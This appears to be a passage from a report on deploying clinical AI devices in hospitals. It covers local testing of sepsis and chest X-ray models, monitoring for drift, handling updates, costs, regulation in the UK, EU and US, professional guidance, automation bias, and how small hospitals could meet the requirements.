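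| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis patients left out for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Share of all sepsis patients caught | 42% | 51% | 54% | 48% |

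The thresholds are the clearest reason for a hospital to test a model locally. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of the patients in the analysis, even though each site had already tuned the model to its own records.

The last two rows show how a reported sensitivity can leave out patients. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before they had one. At Michigan that was 30% of all patients with sepsis. The model caught 60% of the rest, or about 42% of the total. A hospital should also check whether an imaging device's reported sensitivity leaves out patients whose images the device rejected.

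Even these figures may be too favourable. The study defined sepsis partly by orders for cultures and antibiotics, which an alert could have prompted. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both versions silently, so that alerts could not influence the orders, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care.

The first version stayed in use after the 2021 study. Epic told Wong and colleagues that more than 100 organisations were still using it in August 2025, and 95 were using the second. Wong and colleagues also write that health systems commonly introduce such tools without testing them internally, citing a survey of US hospitals by Nong and colleagues.

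### What to count after the launch

A device that passed its tests can perform worse later, which is called drift. The cause can be a new scanner, a change in the patients or a software update. Drift is hard to notice because clinicians check positive results and seldom look again at negative ones.

The earliest sign is usually a change in the number of flags. In the example, the second check produces about 14 flags a week. If nothing has changed, the weekly count should nearly always fall between 3 and 25, and the four-week count between 33 and 78. If an update halved the number of flags, the department would probably notice within a month or two. But the count can also change because the patients have changed, for example in a bad winter for pneumonia. If the device's flags rise while the readers' own reports of suspicious findings stay level, the device is the more likely cause.

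Cancers that both the reader and the device missed are much harder to count. In the example, about 23,300 X-rays a year get no flag from the device and a report that raises no suspicion. Seven of them show a cancer that a radiologist could see. Somebody rereading a random sample would have to look at more than 3,000 to find one. Rereading the X-rays that scored just below the threshold would find one in about 1,400, which is still a lot of work.

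The department can get an earlier warning from cancers that readers find without the device. It runs the device on every X-ray, including the 30 or so each quarter that readers report as suspicious and that turn out to be cancer. Suppose the device normally scores 27 of these above its threshold. A fall to 22 or fewer in a quarter is very unlikely to be chance, and the department should investigate. These cancers are easier to detect than the ones readers miss, so the figure overstates the device's sensitivity, but a sudden fall is still informative.

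Matching the department's records to the cancer registry finds the remaining missed cancers a year or more later. The department should also count rejected images, late results and the share of flags that the second radiologist dismisses.

Many NHS trusts could not do this now. Ramsay and colleagues found that seven of the ten networks had trouble providing even the baseline figures that NHS England required, partly because staff had to link records from different systems. The networks also struggled to follow up cases where the reader and the software disagreed. Chris Sherlaw-Johnson, who worked on the evaluation, told Nuffield Trust that he was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the effects, and that NHS England had apparently not considered this when choosing which sites to fund. The typical trust may be worse still, because for the second phase of the evaluation,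 Ramsay, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, planned to study three trusts closely and required them to have good prospects of usable data.

### Updates, moving the device and withdrawing it

An update can change the scores, so the old threshold may no longer give the same sensitivity. Before accepting an update, the department can run both versions on the 1,000 stored images from its first test and review the cases that only one version flags. Suppose the new version misses ten cancers that the old one flagged and flags two that the old one missed. If the versions were equally good at detecting cancers, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 4% of the time. The department would have reason to refuse the update or lower the threshold.

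The department must not share its test images with the manufacturer, because a device will look better than it is on images that the manufacturer has used to tune it. Some NHS trusts gave suppliers example data to adapt the software to local conditions, which is reasonable if those images are kept out of the test. The purchase contract should give the hospital notice of each update and the right to keep the old version while it tests the new one.

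When results disappoint, the hospital has to work out whether the device or its position is at fault. If the flags are as accurate as before but patients gain nothing, another position may suit the device better. A triage device might do more good, for example, once the hospital has same-day CT slots. If the flags have become less accurate, the hospital can return the device to silent mode, which protects patients from its errors while the engineers look for the cause. It should withdraw the device if nobody can find the cause, or if the results cross one of the limits set before launch.

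A hospital may have to stop using a device whether it wants to or not, as one site in the English evaluation did when its software supplier went bankrupt. A hospital that had removed human readings would then need its outage cover to last until it found another device. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found that many authors recommend rules for retiring a model, but it found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire models in practice.

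### What it costs, and who can afford it

In the second phase of the English evaluation, the software was slightly cheaper and slightly more effective than the care that preceded it. Kevin Herbert, the economist on the team, told Nuffield Trust that the gain in health was negligible. The comparison was with the period just before the launch, so other improvements made at the same time could account for some of the saving. The number of people sent for follow-up rose in some trusts and fell in others, and trusts without serious shortages of CT capacity did better.

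Other changes also make the programme's claims hard to judge. Civil Service World's *Healing 'pilotitis'* (2026), an article by the consultancy KPMG, reports that the software has helped review 3.2 million chest X-rays and that turnaround for abnormal ones has halved, much as the government claims. But Ramsay and colleagues found that some networks in the first phase were also standardising report codes, replacing IT systems and reorganising their reporting. Some of these changes were already reducing backlogs before the software went live.

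The £21 million fund is about £318,000 per trust, or roughly £6.60 for each of the 3.2 million X-rays. The true cost is higher, because trusts did not record all the staff time. Herbert describes the recorded set-up costs as modest for a radiology department. But IT specialists, data managers and clinicians left other work to run the projects, and their inexperience delayed some launches.

A small hospital pays more per patient, because integration, safety approval and monitoring take about the same work however many X-rays it does. A hospital with 5,000 GP chest X-rays a year would also see only about 30 lung cancers, so it would need more than four years to collect the 138 for its first test. Hospitals in a network can pool their cases and share a project manager and an analyst, though each still has to check that the device works with its own scanners. A small hospital without such partners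 should keep a clinician reading every case, because it could not measure how many cancers a rule-out device was missing.

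## What do the guidance and the law tell a hospital to do?

The law and professional guidance rarely specify where in a diagnostic pathway a hospital should place a device. They mainly cover who is responsible for the device, what records and training it needs, and how the hospital should check its performance. Only a few of the documents are binding, and the most detailed advice comes from radiologists' professional bodies, which can't enforce it.

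### What the law requires

In Great Britain, the law on medical radiation most directly restricts where hospitals can place an algorithm in the diagnostic pathway. The government interprets this law as prohibiting autonomous reading of X-rays and CT scans, and rule-out with no human reader, but not the other positions.

Hospitals in England must also meet a clinical safety standard, DCB0160, when they introduce digital systems, and manufacturers must meet a companion standard, DCB0129. The Royal College of Radiologists explains in *AI deployment fundamentals for medical imaging* (2024) that, before using a device, a hospital must consider how it could harm patients and must produce a clinical safety report and a hazard log. The College advises hospitals to record in the log how likely false alarms and missed disease are, what harm they could do, and how staff training and silent mode reduce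 the risk.

The contents of the log depend on the device's position in the pathway. With triage, the main hazard is that an ill patient the device misses waits longer. With concurrent reading, a radiologist may drop a correct suspicion because the device marked nothing. A hospital that moves a device from triage to concurrent reading should therefore redo the assessment, even if the software stays the same.

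Hospitals in the European Union will have further duties under the AI Act. The Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an outside assessment before sale, as most diagnostic software does. A hospital using such a device will have to follow the manufacturer's instructions, appoint people with the competence, training and authority to oversee the device, monitor how it works, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the hospital has reason to think the device puts patients at risk, it must stop using it and inform the manufacturer and the authorities.

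The manufacturer must design the device so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of automation bias. The Act's rule on oversight doesn't require a person to look at every case. It appears to allow autonomous reading, provided the manufacturer has certification for that use and the hospital's staff can supervise the device in another way, such as by checking a sample of its results.

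These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already cover, including medical devices. The listed uses include systems for triaging emergency patients, so a hospital whose device sorts emergency scans should ask the manufacturer which date applies. The European Commission has consulted on guidelines for classifying high-risk AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026). The trade association MedTech Europe replied that the law could be uncertain for devices that combine fixed rules with AI.

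US device rules apply mainly to manufacturers. FDA clearance limits what a manufacturer may claim about a device, but a hospital can use a cleared device for another purpose. The American Hospital Association lists other federal rules that affect hospitals, including a ban on discrimination by any provider that receives federal money. Suppliers of certified health records systems must also meet transparency requirements for AI.

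US law exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, so it matters more for alerts built into a records system. A hospital can't assume that the FDA has reviewed the accuracy of such an alert, so it is more important to test the alert on the hospital's own patients.

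### What radiologists' professional bodies advise

The Royal College of Radiologists comes closest to advising hospitals where to place a device. It tells them to define the problem and where it occurs in the pathway before they look for a product. They should then agree at which step or steps to put the device, who will and will not use it, and how the pathway will change as a result. If patients are to go straight from X-ray to CT, for example, the hospital must have enough scanner time and staff.

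This advice dates from November 2024, before the LungIMPACT results, which support it. The College gives worklist prioritisation and diagnostic support as examples of positions, but it doesn't rank them or say how a hospital should choose between them.

To make the choice easier, the College also proposes trials whose results depend on what a device does in the pathway rather than on the particular product. A trial of one device can take so long that the manufacturer replaces the software before the results come out. If a trial showed that immediate use of one device sharply shortened the time to a cancer diagnosis, a hospital could install any other device that was at least as accurate.

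Such a trial would in effect test a device's position in the diagnostic pathway rather than a particular product. This is reasonable for triage, where the benefit depends mainly on how quickly and accurately the device flags a case. The disappointing result in LungIMPACT should therefore apply to other companies' triage devices in similar hospitals. The approach is less reasonable when clinicians see the output, because two equally accurate devices may display it differently, for example by showing or hiding marks with low scores.

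In the United States, the American College of Radiology (2026) has approved a practice parameter for imaging AI, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The parameter is advisory and covers setting up a governance group, keeping an inventory of devices and their versions, testing each device locally before use, and monitoring it afterwards, with rules for when to stop using it.

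The draft of the American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that went to the Council is more detailed, though the approved wording may differ. It recommends that only doctors who could do the same work without the device use its output. It also advises against storing an output permanently or passing it on until such a doctor has incorporated it into the normal reporting process.

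A hospital that followed this draft advice strictly could not use autonomous reading. It would also have difficulty sending a stroke alert to a doctor who can't interpret the scan, even though the FDA's triage category exists for devices that notify clinicians before the report is ready. Sending a message that the scan needs urgent reading, without reporting a finding, might be an acceptable compromise.

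The two colleges also differ on using a device outside its intended purpose. The American draft would allow a practice to use triage software for diagnosis if it made an informed decision to do so. The Royal College of Radiologists considers a match between the device's intended purpose and the hospital's problem a key part of implementation. The British position is safer, because a US hospital that used triage flags as a second opinion would have to collect its own evidence of their accuracy.

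A joint statement from radiology societies in the United States, Canada, Europe, Australia and New Zealand, published in January 2024, addresses many of the same topics for developers, regulators and buyers. It also discusses how to judge whether a device is suitable for autonomous use. The Royal College of Radiologists refers hospitals to the statement.

### The same questions for each document

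| | Royal College of Radiologists | American College of Radiology, draft | EU AI Act | NHS standard DCB0160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binding on hospitals | No | No | Yes, once the postponed duties apply | Yes, in England |
| Where the output enters | The hospital decides and records the position | The practice decides, but a qualified doctor should handle the output before others receive it | Wherever the manufacturer's instructions allow | The hospital decides and assesses the hazards |
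| Who is responsible for acting | Trained reporters, who must validate the findings | The practice and the doctors who use the device | The hospital, through the people it appoints to oversee the device | The hospital, for managing the hazards |
| Automation bias | Train staff, who should read the image first | No specific advice | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it | Covered if the hospital lists it as a hazard |
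| Deskilling | Consider the effect on staff training | No specific advice | No specific duty | Covered if the hospital lists it as a hazard |
| Testing before use | Accuracy on local patients, then silent mode | Local testing against targets set in advance | None by the hospital | A risk assessment, but no set accuracy test |

All four leave the hospital responsible for how it uses the device. Both professional bodies want tests on local patients, but neither sets a minimum number of cases. A hospital could therefore say it had tested a device locally whether it had run it on 20 patients with the disease or on 500.

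Hospitals also largely decide the response pathway themselves. The Royal College of Radiologists wants staff to agree on who will use the output and how patients will move to the next test, but it sets no time limits. A department could follow all of the College's advice and still have nobody assigned to answer an alert at night.

### Automation bias and deskilling in the guidance

The Royal College of Radiologists says automation bias occurs when users don't know how AI works or what its strengths and weaknesses are, so it recommends training. During silent mode, the hospital should collect teaching examples, including impressive catches, false alarms and missed disease, and tell staff how often to expect errors.

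Realistic examples are probably more useful than a general lecture, but ChatGPT's errors also misled physicians who had taken a course on AI, so ignorance is unlikely to be the only cause of these mistakes. No trial has shown that hospitals can rely on training to prevent them.

The College also wants users to interpret the image before they open the output, and suggests that the software require an extra click to show it. Interpreting the image first gives clinicians practice at reading without the software, but in the Milan experiment it did little to stop radiologists from following wrong recommendations.

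The College says confidence levels may also help, but warns that manufacturers define them differently. One company's "80%" could mean that 80% of such flags are correct, while another's could be a score with no direct connection to the patient's risk. The experiments have not settled whether showing these figures helps.

There is less advice on deskilling. The Royal College of Radiologists tells hospitals to consider how AI will affect the training of radiologists, radiographers and medical physicists, but it doesn't recommend device-free sessions or regular tests of unaided skill. The American draft recommends that users learn how to return to working without AI when the system fails. This only works if staff can still read unaided, so a hospital should check whether they can. Little is known about deskilling outside colonoscopy, so it is reasonable that the guidance doesn't prescribe a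 schedule of unaided work.

### Accreditation and the American registry

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published guidance on AI in September 2025 with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and hospital group. HealthExec's *Healthcare AI today* reports that the guidance makes recommendations in seven areas, from governance to quality monitoring and user training, for organisations at every stage of adoption. The guidance also recommends that hospitals give staff a confidential way to report AI risks. These reports could reveal problems that a performance chart would not show, such as alerts that nobody answers.

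The document's recommendations are not accreditation standards, although HealthExec warns that a hospital without such a process may come into conflict with the Joint Commission. The recommendations are also too general to help a hospital choose between triage and second reading.

The law firm Baker Donelson calls the partnership "A New Standard of Care" in *AI Governance in Health Care*. The firm treats human review as a baseline for AI that affects patients, because models make errors and clinicians with automation bias often fail to correct them. But if clinicians often miss the errors, asking a clinician to check isn't enough, and the hospital also needs to measure how many errors the check catches.

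The American College of Radiology runs a recognition scheme for imaging departments, ARCH-AI, based on much the same steps as its practice parameter. It also runs a registry, Assess-AI, to which hospitals send their devices' outputs and the corresponding radiology reports, with patients' identities removed. A language model extracts the findings from each report, and the registry measures how often the device and the report agree. A hospital can compare itself with others that use AI for the same purpose and investigate the disagreements locally.

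This could spare hospitals a lot of manual work, but high agreement doesn't prove that a device is accurate. If the radiologist and the device miss the same disease, the registry counts an agreement. Automation bias can also make a device look better than it is. Suppose a device misses 100 brain bleeds. Radiologists who can't see its output find 71 of them, while those who can see it find only 39, the same proportions as for the missed cancers in the mammography study by Taib and colleagues. The registry would record 71 disagreements in the first case and 39 in the second, so the device would appear to perform better when radiologists missed 32 more bleeds.

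A hospital can check for this by measuring agreement during silent mode and again after launch. If agreement rises without a change in the software or the patients, readers may have started to follow the device. The registry's results are also of limited use for some of the devices hospitals argue about most. The College's list of uses includes brain bleeds, pulmonary embolism and misplaced tubes, but not lung nodules or breast cancer.

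### NICE's advice and the government's plans

NICE's guidance differs by device. In 2023 it recommended chest X-ray software for GP referrals only in research or with funding from outside the core NHS budget. The Royal College of Radiologists says hospitals already using the software should do so under a proper evaluation. In January 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use four fracture-detection devices in urgent care while it collects more evidence. It later did the same for a device that assesses skin lesions.

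The difference is defensible because studies have found that fracture devices clearly improve sensitivity, whereas NICE had almost no evidence on chest X-ray software for GP patients. In urgent care, a radiologist or reporting radiographer usually reports the X-ray later too, and can catch a mistake.

None of this advice compels a hospital to buy a device or forbids it from doing so. The government plans to put chest X-ray tools in every English trust by 2029. A trust can follow both the plan and NICE's advice only if it evaluates the software as it introduces it. It would need to pay somebody to link the X-rays to CT dates and diagnoses, which many trusts in the earlier national programme struggled to do.

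### The National Commission's 44 recommendations

The MHRA set up an independent commission in September 2025 to advise on future regulation. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026) published its recommendations on 10 September, and the government accepted all 44 on 6 October (MHRA, *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI*, 2026). Acceptance doesn't immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026). A detailed implementation plan is due by spring 2027.

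Mondaq's *Regulating AI In Healthcare* lists the recommendations that affect hospitals most. Recommendation 28 is that contracts between manufacturers and healthcare providers should state clearly who is responsible for what, including who puts the required risk controls in place. Recommendation 33 is that providers should train their staff to use the technology. Recommendation 18 concerns better ways to report problems and share information throughout a device's life.

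The change to contracts could help hospitals soon, because they can negotiate new terms without waiting for a new law. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports the Commission's concern that frontline staff could be "left carrying the full weight" of responsibility after deployment. A contract could require the manufacturer to warn the hospital before each update, supply the data needed for monitoring, and respond to a suspected fault within a fixed time. The hospital would agree to use the device only at the point in the diagnostic pathway where the hospital had tested it.

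Another part of the government's response could directly affect where hospitals place devices in the pathway. Burges Salmon reports that the MHRA will consult by spring 2027 on how it determines a device's intended purpose, taking account of the device's functions, design and context of use. At present, a manufacturer can describe a product narrowly but design it in a way that encourages broader use. For example, if a triage device displays a coloured patch over a tumour, that display encourages the radiologist to use it for detection. A new approach might require the manufacturer to provide evidence for that use too, although the details are undecided.

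The Commission also wants the MHRA to authorise new AI in stages. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) explains that hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully once it had performed safely in practice. This resembles a limited launch with the regulator involved. It could produce evidence from real patients earlier if hospitals have the staff to supervise the device and collect the results.

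Hospitals may not have the capacity, skills and systems to implement and monitor AI safely. Jennifer Dixon, chief executive of the Health Foundation, which supplied research to the Commission, said the real test would be whether the NHS has them. Mondaq's article also expects the recommendations to increase the work of collecting performance data and responding to it. The government's answer is an AI Readiness Toolbox for assessing and preparing healthcare organisations. HTN reports that hospitals would also share their methods and have access to a repository of other organisations' practices.

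The Commission recognised that clinicians could become a "liability sink" when AI goes wrong. Sarah Townley of Medical Protection, which supports doctors facing claims, welcomed this in Healthcare Management and agreed that professionals should not answer for risks they can't realistically manage. A hospital could apply that principle now by checking whether radiologists have enough time to review each flag before holding them responsible for the review.

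### Which advice rests on trials?

The advice to examine the whole pathway first has the best support from trials. LungIMPACT and radioX suggest that earlier reports lead to earlier diagnoses only if the hospital also speeds up the CT scan. The comparison between the trials is indirect, and radioX was small, but neither trial supports buying a triage device before examining what happens after the report.

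The case for local testing comes from problems that particular hospitals had with devices such as the sepsis and kidney models. Nobody has randomised hospitals to test a device or skip the test. Such a trial isn't needed to justify a basic check, but it could show how much testing is worth its cost.

The recommendations for governance groups, inventories and most training rest on expert opinion. The Royal College of Radiologists used an expert panel with comments from a wider reference group, and committees of the two American societies wrote the practice parameter. Some of this advice hardly needs a trial to support it. For example, a hospital can't investigate an error from last March if it doesn't know which version of the device it was running then. The benefit of a governance group is less certain, because a committee that seldom meets can delay a useful device as easily as it can stop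 a bad one.

Human oversight has strong public support, but trials don't show that it always improves accuracy. After workshops with 78 members of the public in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York, the Health Foundation concluded that accuracy was their top priority and that human oversight was a critical condition for using AI. These two wishes can conflict. In the study of bowel disease in children, radiologists using the device found far fewer of the sick children than the device did alone. Always requiring a human is therefore a decision about trust and accountability as much as accuracy.

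### Could a small hospital comply?

With help, a small hospital could produce most of the documents it needs, which include a data-protection assessment, a safety case, an evaluation plan and training records. The Royal College of Radiologists also wants a core working group and a wider group that includes clinicians, managers, patients, and finance, IT and procurement staff, all with protected time. If a hospital has four radiologists, protecting one day a week for one of them would take 5% of their combined working time.

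The American draft is more flexible. One person can fill several roles, and a parent organisation, the supplier or a regional group can provide some of the expertise. But the supplier should not decide whether its own product has passed. The draft would also exclude manufacturers from governance discussions about their products, so a small hospital would need an independent analyst, perhaps shared with nearby hospitals.

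Testing is harder for hospitals to share fully, because their scanners and patients differ. If a hospital that sees 30 lung cancers a year ran the device on all 30 X-rays and it flagged 27, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 74% to 97%. That range is too wide for the hospital to choose between two good devices or to approve one for rule-out.

The result can still reveal a serious fault. If the device's sensitivity is 90%, it will flag 22 or fewer of the 30 cancers less than 1% of the time. If a scanner problem has reduced its sensitivity to 60%, it will flag that few about 96% of the time. Checking for such faults fits the Royal College of Radiologists' purpose for the test, which is to confirm that the device works as intended locally, not to measure its accuracy afresh. A small hospital could therefore rely on a larger neighbour's accuracy figures if it uses the same software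 version and threshold, and run its own 30 cases to check for a fault.

Small hospitals might have to wait longer for the newest devices. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare's *Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission into the Regulation of AI* (2026) record a discussion about accrediting providers with high "AI readiness" so they could offer earlier access. Large teaching hospitals would find it easiest to qualify. Patients elsewhere would avoid some early faults, but hospitals with too few radiologists, which may have the most to gain, could be among the last to get a device that works. Accrediting imaging networks instead of individual hospitals would reduce that problem, as long as each site still checked the device on local patients.
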